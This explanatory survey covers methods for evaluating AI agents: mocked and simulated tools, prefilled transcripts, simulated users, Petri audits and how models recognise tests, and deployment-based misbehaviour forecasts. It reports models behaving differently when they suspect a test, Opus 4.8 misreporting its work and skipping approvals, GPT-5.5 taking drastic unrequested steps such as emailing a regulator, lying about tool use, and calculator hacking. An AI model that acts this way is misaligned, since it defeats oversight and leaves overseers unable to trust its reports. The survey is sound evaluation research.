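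Tools that rarely fail can also hide differences between agents. Guo and colleagues compared agents that follow a single line of reasoning with agents that can go back and try another path. With simulated tools, GPT-4o solved 32.0% of the tasks using the first method and 30.9% using the second, and the two other models also scored almost the same with both. Guo and colleagues had expected going back to help more. They suggest that its advantage shrank because fewer tools failed, so agents had less reason to retry.

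Evaluators can add random errors to a mock. In *ClawEnvKit*, a quarter of all calls return "too many requests" or a server error. This tests whether the agent retries, but it doesn't reproduce errors that depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as a shop's refusal to refund the same order twice. A 25% error rate may also reward persistence too much if the real service fails only 1% of the time.

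The content of a mocked error message can also affect what the agent does next. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with the real ones and found that tools written only from documentation returned generic errors instead of the service's own codes and formats. An agent that reads "invalid request" instead of "refund already issued" may try the refund again.

### Actions the agent never chose

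Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent admits its mistakes. The evaluator gives the agent a prefilled transcript in which it refunded $40 without asking the customer, and the agent has to write the next message. If this agent always asks before issuing a refund, it would never have got into that situation, so the test shows how it responds to someone else's conduct presented as its own.

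Evaluators can use prefilled runs to measure how often an agent conceals a violation they wrote into its transcript, but the risk also depends on how often the agent commits that violation itself. Suppose the agent conceals the missing consent in 40% of the prefilled runs but skips the consent question in only 1 in 1,000 of its own runs. If it responds to its own violations in the same way, it would commit and conceal this violation in about 0.04% of runs. It may respond differently, because the evaluator's transcript lacks the reasoning that would have led this agent to skip the question.

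Models can sometimes tell that they did not write the earlier messages. Wang and colleagues tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games. They chose questions that a model had answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the inserted texts, depending on the insertion method, and none of the text it had written itself.

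A model may also resist inserted text without recognising that it was inserted. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 28% of cases while still accepting that it had written the reply. The evaluator therefore can't assume that the inserted text had its intended effect because the model didn't object to it. In another experiment, with 14 models, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 pointed out a replaced message without being asked.

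In safety tests that began with seriously harmful behaviour, Opus 4.5 denied, when asked, that 88% of the transcripts were its own. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts of harmful behaviour by Opus 4.5 itself, so it is unclear how often the model recognised that a transcript wasn't its own and how often it was reluctant to accept responsibility for bad conduct. Still, if a model stops because it recognises that it didn't write the transcript, developers may overestimate how safely it would behave after its own harmful actions.

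Some of the clues that lead a model to disown earlier messages are accidental. The evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed how often it disowned the messages. Evaluators can remove such clues, but they also need control transcripts that the model wrote itself. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the transcripts from other models and most of its own successful ones, so its answers were almost useless for telling the two apart.

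A transcript can also lead a model into behaviour it would otherwise avoid. Voroshilov cites a 2026 study by Menon and colleagues in which current models kept to their assigned goal under direct pressure but drifted from it when they continued runs started by weaker agents. A prefilled transcript can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often a model recognises that a transcript is not its own and, separately, how often it departs from the transcript's behaviour.

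### A limit on the bias

There is a mathematical limit on how far mocked results can shift an agent's success rate. Suppose that, after any history the mocked and real runs have in common, the next mocked result differs from the real one with a probability of at most ε. If p is the success rate and a run has T steps, then:

|p(mocked) − p(real)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

The proof uses a technique called coupling, which means imagining the mocked and real runs side by side with the same random choices.

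1. Both runs start with the same request, so the agent takes the same first action in each.
2. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the mocked and real tools return the same result. The histories are then still identical, so the agent's next action is the same too.
3. Repeating this for every step, the histories are identical after T steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.
4. Identical histories get the same grade. The success rates can therefore differ only because of the remaining runs, which make up at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ of the total.

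The last step assumes that the grader looks only at the history. If it also checks the shop's database, the databases have to match as well.

If 2% of the mocked results are wrong at each step (ε = 0.02), the measured success rate over 30 steps (T = 30) could be wrong by up to 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or 45 percentage points.

| Chance of a wrong result per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
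| 0.1% | 1 point | 3 points | 10 points |
| 2% | 18 points | 45 points | 87 points |
| 10% | 65 points | 96 points | Almost 100 points |

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same reasoning for programs that learn from an imperfect model of their environment. They show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between the probability distributions over states in the model and in the real environment. (They write ε as ε_T/2, because they add up the differences between the two distributions in both directions.) Adding the errors from each step would give a weaker limit of Tε, which is 60 points in the 30-step example and passes 100 points after 50 steps.

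Lobel and Parr also give an example in which the error is as large as their theory allows. A good state lasts forever in one environment, while in the other each step has a probability ε of leading to a permanent bad state. The equivalent for an agent would be real tools that always work and mocks that, at 2% of steps, return a wrong result that the agent can't recover from. After 30 steps, the agent would succeed every time with the real tools and 55% of the time with the mocks.

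The formula resembles Ross and Bagnell's bound for single-step errors, but here the errors are in the tool results rather than the agent's actions. Both describe the worst case.

### Why the actual bias may be smaller

The limit treats every wrong result as fatal, but many are harmless. If the mocked receipt number is R-53 instead of R-52, the agent reports a different number and nothing else changes. The agent may also notice a wrong result and recover.

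In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how often one wrong result ruins a run. After the agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram changed one argument, for example from London to Manchester. The agent then received a valid result for the wrong request, much as it would from a mock that returned the wrong order.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. The effect was larger in pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed for other reasons. In those pairs, the agents solved 277 tasks without the change, but failed 186 of these (67%) when given a single wrong result.

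The exact figure may not apply to other agents. The software around the models did not show them which parameters the tools required, and it ended the run if a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together. Better software would probably have given the models more chances to recover.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a mock causes 8% of runs to pass wrongly and 6% to fail wrongly, the success rate is only two points too high, although 14% of the verdicts are wrong. The balance may differ for another agent, because one that never checks its work will get more undeserved passes, while a careful one will get more undeserved failures.

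In Gurram's experiment, the altered argument raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate only from 94.9% to 95.4%. The increase was small because the model called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, leaving no argument to alter, and not because it was unusually robust.

On the other hand, an ε of 2% may be far too optimistic. Errors in hand-made mocks usually depend on the route the agent takes. The mocks are right on the expected route but can be wrong every time on another. The mocked lookup that keeps returning "delivered" is wrong in every run that checks the order after the refund. At that step ε is 1, so the formula doesn't limit the bias.

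The coupling argument also shows that, in such cases, the success rates can't differ by more than the share of runs with at least one wrong reply. If 6% of runs look up the order after the refund, and only that lookup returns a wrong reply, the bias is at most six percentage points. An evaluator can estimate this share by checking the logs for replies that don't fit the agent's earlier actions.

Comparing individual simulated replies with those from the real tools helps find the wrong ones. *MCP-Persona* did this with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failed, from Lark, a workplace app. It reconstructed the state before each interaction so that the simulated and real tools started from the same point. This can catch replies that are wrong only in certain states, but it doesn't cover requests that nobody recorded.

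### Experiments with mocked and real tools

Very few experiments have run the same agents with both mocked and real tools. In a small pilot by Gurram, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, which included a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. This difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval for real minus simulated, −5.6 to 1.2 points).

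GPT-4.1 showed a larger difference. Its rate was 23.8% with simulated tools and 8.8 points lower with real ones. But in most of the pairs where a model's two runs had different outcomes, the runs had diverged before any tool returned a result, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. The pilot also provides little evidence about the distortions described above, because it didn't measure task success and counted only answers from runs in which no tool call had succeeded.

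Guo and colleagues compared the success of three models on 158 queries using real web services and using two language models that imitated the services. Scores were clearly lower when GPT-4o imitated the services, but close to the real ones when a specially trained model did. They kept only queries for which the real services worked, so the comparison leaves out the effect of unreliable tools. It also doesn't cover hand-made mocks, since language models generated the imitated replies.

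A tianpan.co post mentions an agent that scored 91% in evaluation but succeeded only 68% of the time in production. The post gives no source for these figures, and the two sets of tasks may have differed in ways unrelated to mocking.

Benchmark designers have paid more attention to validating simulated users and grading than to validating simulated tools. *MultiVerse* (2026) compares itself with 33 other benchmarks and records whether each one validated its simulated users and its grading, but not whether it checked its simulated tools against real ones. It is fairly well established that a wrong intermediate result can ruin a run, but not how often hand-made mocks return one.

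### When a mock is harmless

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats every tool call as either a read or a write on a database. Only writes change the database's state. This distinction helps evaluators decide which calls they can mock safely.

| Call in the refund task | Is a fixed reply safe? |
|---|---|
| Read the return policy | Yes, because nothing in the run changes the policy |
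| Look up order 118 before the refund | Yes, if a request for another order does not return order 118 |
| Issue the refund, with more steps to follow | No, because later lookups have to show the refund |
| Issue the refund as the last action | Yes, if the evaluator grades the arguments of the call |
| Look up the order after the refund | No, because the right reply depends on what the agent did |
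| Send the customer a satisfaction survey | Yes, if no later step uses the result |

A read-only call is safe to mock only if no earlier action could have changed the information it returns. The prepared results also have to agree with one another. For example, if the order lookup returns a delivery date of 1 March and another tool returns 20 April as today's date, the refund is no longer within the 30-day limit.

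A final action is safe to mock because there are no later steps to distort. For example, if that action is a refund, the evaluator can check that the agent tried to send the right amount to the right card, but not that the shop would have accepted the request. To test what the agent does after a rejection, the evaluator has to let the run continue.

Some systems mock only the tools that change data. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it in a benchmark. For customer-service tasks, it simulates the tools that make changes but runs read-only tools on the benchmark's real database, so the agent starts with accurate customer and order records. After a simulated refund, the real database would still show order 118 as "delivered" unless the software applied the simulated change to later lookups. A mocked refund tool also needs to affect later lookups. If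 it saves each refund in a record that the order lookup reads, it acts as a small sandbox in which the agent can see the effect of its own action.

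## Using a language model to play the tools

Anyone who writes mocks by hand has to foresee every call the agent might make. A tool simulator avoids this by having a language model read each call and write a result. If the agent looks up the customer's profile before issuing a refund, it gets a plausible profile even though nobody prepared one. But a plausible result can still be wrong, and the agent may recognise it as fake.

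### What the simulator sees

Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, the manual for a software library for testing agents, describes a typical design. The developer supplies the tool's name, a description, its parameters and the form of the result, but no working code. Each call then goes through four steps:

1. The software writes a prompt with the tool's description, the arguments of the call, the starting state and a record of earlier calls.
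2. A language model writes a result in the required form.
3. The agent receives the result as if a real tool had returned it.
4. The software adds the call and its result to the record.

For the refund task, the starting state might be "order 118, $40, delivered 12 days ago, card P-7". That description doesn't change during the run, so the simulator's only information about the refund is in the record of earlier calls. The developer also has to make the refund tool and the order lookup share a record. Otherwise each tool has its own, and the lookup's results would not include the refund.

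The record holds 20 calls by default and drops the oldest when it is full. In a long run, the record could drop the refund call while the prompt still describes the order as delivered. A later lookup would then probably return "delivered". The developer can raise the limit, which makes the prompts longer.

A language model may also answer the same tool call differently each time. This is a problem for Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* train small models by having them attempt the same simulated task many times. If the replies vary at random, the same action can look good in one attempt and bad in the next. Their simulator therefore keeps a table of calls and replies for each task, and reuses an earlier reply when a new call means the same as an earlier one. The tables average about 30 entries, so they fit in the prompt.

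That works well for information that never changes, but the table matches calls by tool and arguments, not by state. A second lookup of order 118 after the refund would still return "delivered", as it would with a fixed-reply mock.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits the simulator's job into two stages. The first decides whether the call is valid. Ordinary code checks that the required arguments are present and have the right type, and then a language model checks less mechanical conditions, such as whether an order exists. If anything is wrong, the agent gets an error message. Otherwise the second stage writes a result, which must agree with the description of the current state wherever the two overlap, and the simulator makes up the rest.

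### Early evidence from ToolEmu

The approach goes back to ToolEmu, the safety test in which GPT-4 played the tools. According to Li and colleagues, even the safest agent in that test made tool-related mistakes 23.9% of the time, and human reviewers judged 68.8% of the identified failures to be real-world risks.

Almost a third of the reported failures were therefore invalid. If the same share of the safest agent's failures were invalid, its failure rate would be about 16% instead of 23.9%, not counting any failures that ToolEmu missed. These figures date from the GPT-4 era, so they are a poor guide to current simulators.

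### Comparing the simulator with working code

A more direct test is to run the real code and compare its output with the simulator's. *EnvSimBench* does this for 400 calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service. For each call, the simulator gets the call, the complete state before it and the tool's code. It has to return the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. A program applies the changes and checks whether the new state exactly matches the one the real code produced.

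This is easier in some ways than simulating a whole run. The model can read the code, which many simulators can't, and it starts each call from the correct state, so a mistake on one call can't affect the next. The table shows how often each of seven models got the new state exactly right.

| Model | No change (100 calls) | 1–2 changes (50 calls) | 3–6 changes (200 calls) | 7–12 changes (50 calls) |
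|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% |

The first column covers calls that only read data and calls that fail. The models almost never invented changes there, and the lowest score in any subgroup was 97.5%. But a correct answer requires only an empty list of changes, so a simulator that always returned one would score 100% on these calls and 25% overall. Of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest overall score, 32.5%, and Qwen3.5 had the highest, 42.3%.

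Accuracy falls sharply when a call has to change the state. Refunding order 118 would count as roughly two changes, because it creates a refund record and updates the order's status. On calls with exactly two changes, the models were right 8% to 28% of the time.

Calls that make more changes are not always harder. At five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time, but at seven changes MiniMax-M2.7 reached 50%. The calls with many changes that models got right mostly repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. All seven models failed a call that checks a one-time login code, although it alters only five fields. Those fields are in three different places, and one records the current time.

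The groups with many changes are small, so the benchmark's designers also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The models were right 53% to 81% of the time with one change, 22% to 39% with two and 1% to 6% with five. The best result with twelve changes was 10%.

### What the errors look like

Some errors would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong. In one call, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, which the tool's code had accepted. Three of the models rejected them for supposedly impossible latitudes, such as 38.75, which is roughly that of Lisbon. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were made more than 11 days apart.

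In another call, the agent marked a task as completed. The prompt listed the task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete. Real task managers often don't allow a task to be completed twice, and the model apparently applied that rule instead of using the state in the prompt.

Other errors are harder to notice because the reply is correct and only the state is wrong. Among the failures with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. In the refund task, such a simulator might return "refunded $40, R-52" but leave the order as "delivered". The agent wouldn't notice the error unless it looked up the order again. A grader that checked the simulated state would fail an agent that had handled the refund correctly.

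### Exact matching and reasoning

Exact matching makes the simulators look worse than they would be in use. A single wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, even if the error is harmless, such as a different refund number.

A model cannot predict some values, such as the exact time the real code ran. Depending on the model, 23% to 28% of failures on calls with three or more changes involved such a value. These values explain some, but not most, of the fall in scores. Even if all of those failures counted as correct, GPT-5.4's score on these calls would rise from 19% to only about 42%.

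The replies have a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the expected error messages, largely because it returned "Security not found" without the surrounding formatting, though an agent would still understand the message.

The models in the table also answered without a reasoning phase. Turning reasoning on substantially improved only one of the seven, even though the task amounts to working through code line by line. On calls that change the state, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, but the other six models gained at most about two points, and one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, got slightly worse. With reasoning, the seven models scored between 19% and 25% on these calls.

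Training helped a little more. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on calls from other environments reached 45.3% overall, higher than any of the seven large models in either mode, but it got only 2% of the five-change calls right.

### Why other simulators score above 90%

Castellani and colleagues report much higher accuracy for their two-stage simulator. People checked 200 of its replies and found 94% correct. It also got 98% right on another 498 calls, but these were easy because the state description already contained the answer.

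The best evidence comes from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools have working code. A language model simulating those tools matched the code's result on 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most of the mismatches arose because the model and the code ran their checks in a different order. For example, one checked whether the user was logged in before checking the arguments, and the other checked the arguments first.

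Accuracy was lower, at 86%, in a larger test in which a language model graded thousands of replies. That test left out the easy calls with known answers and concentrated on invalid requests and requests for new information.

*MCP-Persona* takes a different approach. Instead of having a language model answer each call, it has one write a Python program for each tool in advance. The process has three stages:

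1. People write valid calls and run them on the real service, using test accounts.
2. A language model turns these into invalid calls, for example by leaving out a required field or giving two arguments that contradict each other. The real service's error messages show how it handles them.
3. A language model reads the recorded calls and replies and writes a program that behaves the same way. The program stores users, calendars, messages and other records in a file, so later calls can read what earlier ones changed.

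In the comparison with Lark's real tools, these programs matched the real tool's acceptance or rejection of the call in 47 of 50 cases (94%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%. Tools based only on the documentation matched in 29 cases (58%), hardly better than guessing. They rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones.

These results don't contradict the low scores in *EnvSimBench*, because the tests measure different things.

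| Test | What has to be right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *EnvSimBench* | Every field of the state after a call that changes something | 10–23% without reasoning, 19–25% with it |
| Castellani and colleagues | The reply | 94–98% in the smaller tests, 86% in the larger one |
| *MCP-Persona* | Whether the call succeeds or fails | 94% |

GLM-5 would look like a fairly good simulator if judged by its replies alone. On the calls in *EnvSimBench* that change the state, its reply matched the real one word for word 81.7% of the time, but its new state was right only 21.3% of the time.

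Grading the final state works only if that state is correct. An evaluator who reads only the agent's calls and messages can tolerate some hidden errors, but a tool with a wrong state will return a wrong reply as soon as the agent looks up the affected record. It makes sense to keep the records in code and use a language model for text that no later step depends on, such as the wording of a customer's old email.

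Even at 94% accuracy, wrong replies can add up over a long run. By the coupling argument, a 6% chance of a wrong reply at each call could shift the success rate by up to 46 percentage points over ten calls, and a 14% chance could shift it by up to 78. The actual shift is probably much smaller, partly because many of the test calls were deliberately awkward.

The examples suggest that simulators without enough information tend to be too strict. That may be why agents solved fewer tasks when GPT-4o imitated web services in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. An evaluator can easily look for this error by reading the calls that the simulator rejected and checking whether the real tool would reject them too.

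### Simulated customers

A language model that plays the customer can distort scores too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, with a success rate as high as 77.8%.

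People often gave short replies and left out details that the agent then had to ask for. Simulated customers tended to provide everything at once and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. The agent was less successful with four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the task instructions, not because they were more realistic.

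The choice of simulator therefore affects the score. Caban cites a 2026 study by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction to the overall score would not fix both errors.

Asking the simulator to act more like a person may not work either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They recommend testing a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. Until someone has done that, two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents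 faced the same simulated customer.

### When the model recognises the simulation

Even if a simulator is accurate, the model being tested can detect that the tools are simulated. This matters most in safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied the problem in Petri, an Anthropic tool that developers use to check models for misconduct before release. One language model, the auditor, receives a short instruction about what to test. It invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and makes up the results of that model's tool calls. In an earlier study by a team that included some of the same researchers, some models wrote in 17% to 21% of audits that they suspected they were being tested.

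A model can also be suspicious without mentioning it, so Ahlqvist and colleagues used a second measure, the realism win rate. They showed two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, to a copy of the model under test and asked it which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit transcript. If it couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%.

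The win rate depends on the model's judgement as well as on the audit. In one set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, picked the audit as the real transcript 66% of the time. The win rate also measures what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices during a run. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and the ability to pick out audits as an approximate upper bound.

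### Critique refinement

Their main method, critique refinement, uses the model under test to improve its own test. Each time the auditor is about to send a message or a tool result, the following happens:

1. The auditor writes a draft.
2. A copy of the model under test explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the model compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

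In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds of revision in parallel, and the winners then competed in a knockout. The audits covered 149 test instructions.

| Model under test | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model found the refined audits harder to recognise. Voiced suspicion also fell, though GPT-5.5 had rarely voiced any before. But the models still picked out the refined audits in far more than 50% of comparisons, and Opus 4.8 did so in 93%.

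Refinement also made the audits drift from their purpose. The auditor can make a scenario more realistic by dropping the suspicious part, which may be the part that tests the model. A judge scored how well each audit followed its instruction on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell most for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the test into account in only 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The audits that stayed close to their instructions still became more realistic.

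Ahlqvist and colleagues tried using the extra computation for longer audits instead, giving the auditor 235 turns rather than 30 and letting it go back and try other approaches. For three models, the worst behaviour this uncovered was more concerning than anything typical of the refined audits, but the transcripts were less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempts had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits on the same instructions. Longer audits are better for finding as many problems as possible, while refined audits are better when a model might be behaving well only because it recognises the test.

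A realistic tool reply can still be wrong. A reply that rejects a valid observation because of an "invalid latitude" looks like an ordinary software error, and a model asked to choose the more realistic reply might well prefer it to the correct one. Critique refinement doesn't compare tool results with working code, so it can't fix the errors that *EnvSimBench* measures.

### Putting the model in its usual software

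Coding agents usually run inside a program such as Claude Code, which provides instructions, tool definitions and regular reminders. If a simulated test omits these or imitates them badly, the model may detect the difference. Ahlqvist and colleagues built a harness called DISH that runs the model inside the real program and intercepts the messages between the two, so the auditor can still control the model's input. They tested it on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions.

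DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were one or two percentage points and could be due to chance. DISH did not reduce voiced suspicion. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

Many of the scenarios in these comparisons are dramatic, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another computer, while the real transcripts show everyday use. A model could therefore identify the audit from its subject without noticing anything wrong with the simulation. To control for this, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original. With the task held constant, neither method alone brought the win rate for Sonnet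 4.6 or Opus 4.8 up to 20%, and combining the two did not help as it had before. The simulated environment was still distinguishable from the real one. OpenAI's tool simulator starts from recorded conversations instead, which at least removes the need to invent a scenario.

### Mixed effects on measured misconduct

If models behave well only when they recognise a test, more realistic audits should find more misconduct. Scores for concerning behaviour did rise for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash under critique refinement, but they fell for GPT-5.5.

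The results seem to differ because of the scenarios as well as any change in suspicion. The refined audits were longer and less blatant. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst scores came largely from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly told to drop the matter and had no person to turn to. The refined audits never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead.

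Sonnet 4.6 had often refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits. It went along more often when the same harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and sometimes did so after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 had more opportunities to misreport its work in the longer audits. It sometimes skipped a required approval or claimed to have taken actions it had not. Both Claude models also gave in more often to a sympathetic user who disagreed with them.

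These findings are useful because routine requests are closer to what the models face in real use. But they don't show that the models had been hiding misconduct in the ordinary audits. To show that, an evaluator would have to keep the temptation the same and change only the signs that the model is being tested. The scores for concerning behaviour also come from language-model judges that nobody had checked against human raters.

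Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a similar audit of Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell to almost nothing when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Such a drop could mean that the original scenarios provoked behaviour that would rarely occur in practice, or that the new ones no longer test for it. Evaluators can start to separate these explanations by reporting, with each audit's misconduct score, how closely the audit followed its instruction.

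## Resuming recorded real runs with a new model

A company with a popular chatbot has millions of real conversations it can use instead of invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's unreleased models would misbehave. They kept the beginning of each conversation and had the new model write the next turn. After the model's release, they could check the forecast against its real behaviour.

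### From conversation to forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next turn.
3. An automated audit searches the new turns for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A judge labels each turn for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of flagged turns is the forecast.
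5. After the release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the evaluator compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y to mean that model X continues conversations recorded with model Y. If r is the rate of some misbehaviour, r(5.4 → 5.2) is the forecast for GPT-5.4 based on GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) is GPT-5.4's real rate.

Suppose the evaluator draws the message in which the customer agrees to the $40 refund. The prefix contains the old model's order lookup, policy lookup and question. The new model issues the refund, checks the order and reports back, all in one turn. Unlike in single-step scoring, nobody compares these actions with the recorded ones, so the new model doesn't have to follow the same steps.

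The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attachments. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool results.

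GPT-5 labelled both the simulated and the real turns, so the comparison shows how well the simulation predicts what GPT-5 will flag. If GPT-5 misses the same misbehaviour in both, the forecast will still look accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Developers most want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation predicts this, compared with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The set covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so three releases give 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

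The gap comes from five cases that only the simulation got right, three of them about extremism. No model had produced any extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so that test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation looks better, but its advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest.

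Forecasting the actual rates is harder. The table shows five of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
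| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was off by only 4%. The method did worst on calculator hacking, in the last row, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been much closer.

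Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so assuming that nothing would change also gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for that assumption. The forecasts' median error is about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

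Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of this comparison in advance. For each kind of misbehaviour, they scored a forecast rate p by its negative log-likelihood:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

K is the number of flagged turns among N real ones. The score is high when the real count is unlikely under the forecast. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

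The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those kinds are the most important to predict, but the comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least that factor. The simulation was closer for only three of the nine kinds that changed less, and nobody knows before a release which kinds will change.

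There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before the model's release. This is a single retrospective success on a fairly common behaviour.

### Old prefixes or an unfaithful environment?

A forecast can be wrong because the prefixes come from conversations with another model, or because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also letting GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations.

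| Comparison | What differs | Error it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 with real GPT-5.4 turns | The environment | Environment error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 | The source of the prefixes | Prefix error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 with real GPT-5.4 turns | Both | Full forecast error |

The errors multiply:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. They can cancel out. If old prefixes halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is right by accident. An evaluator can measure the two factors only after the release, because the calculation needs conversations with the new model.

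The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

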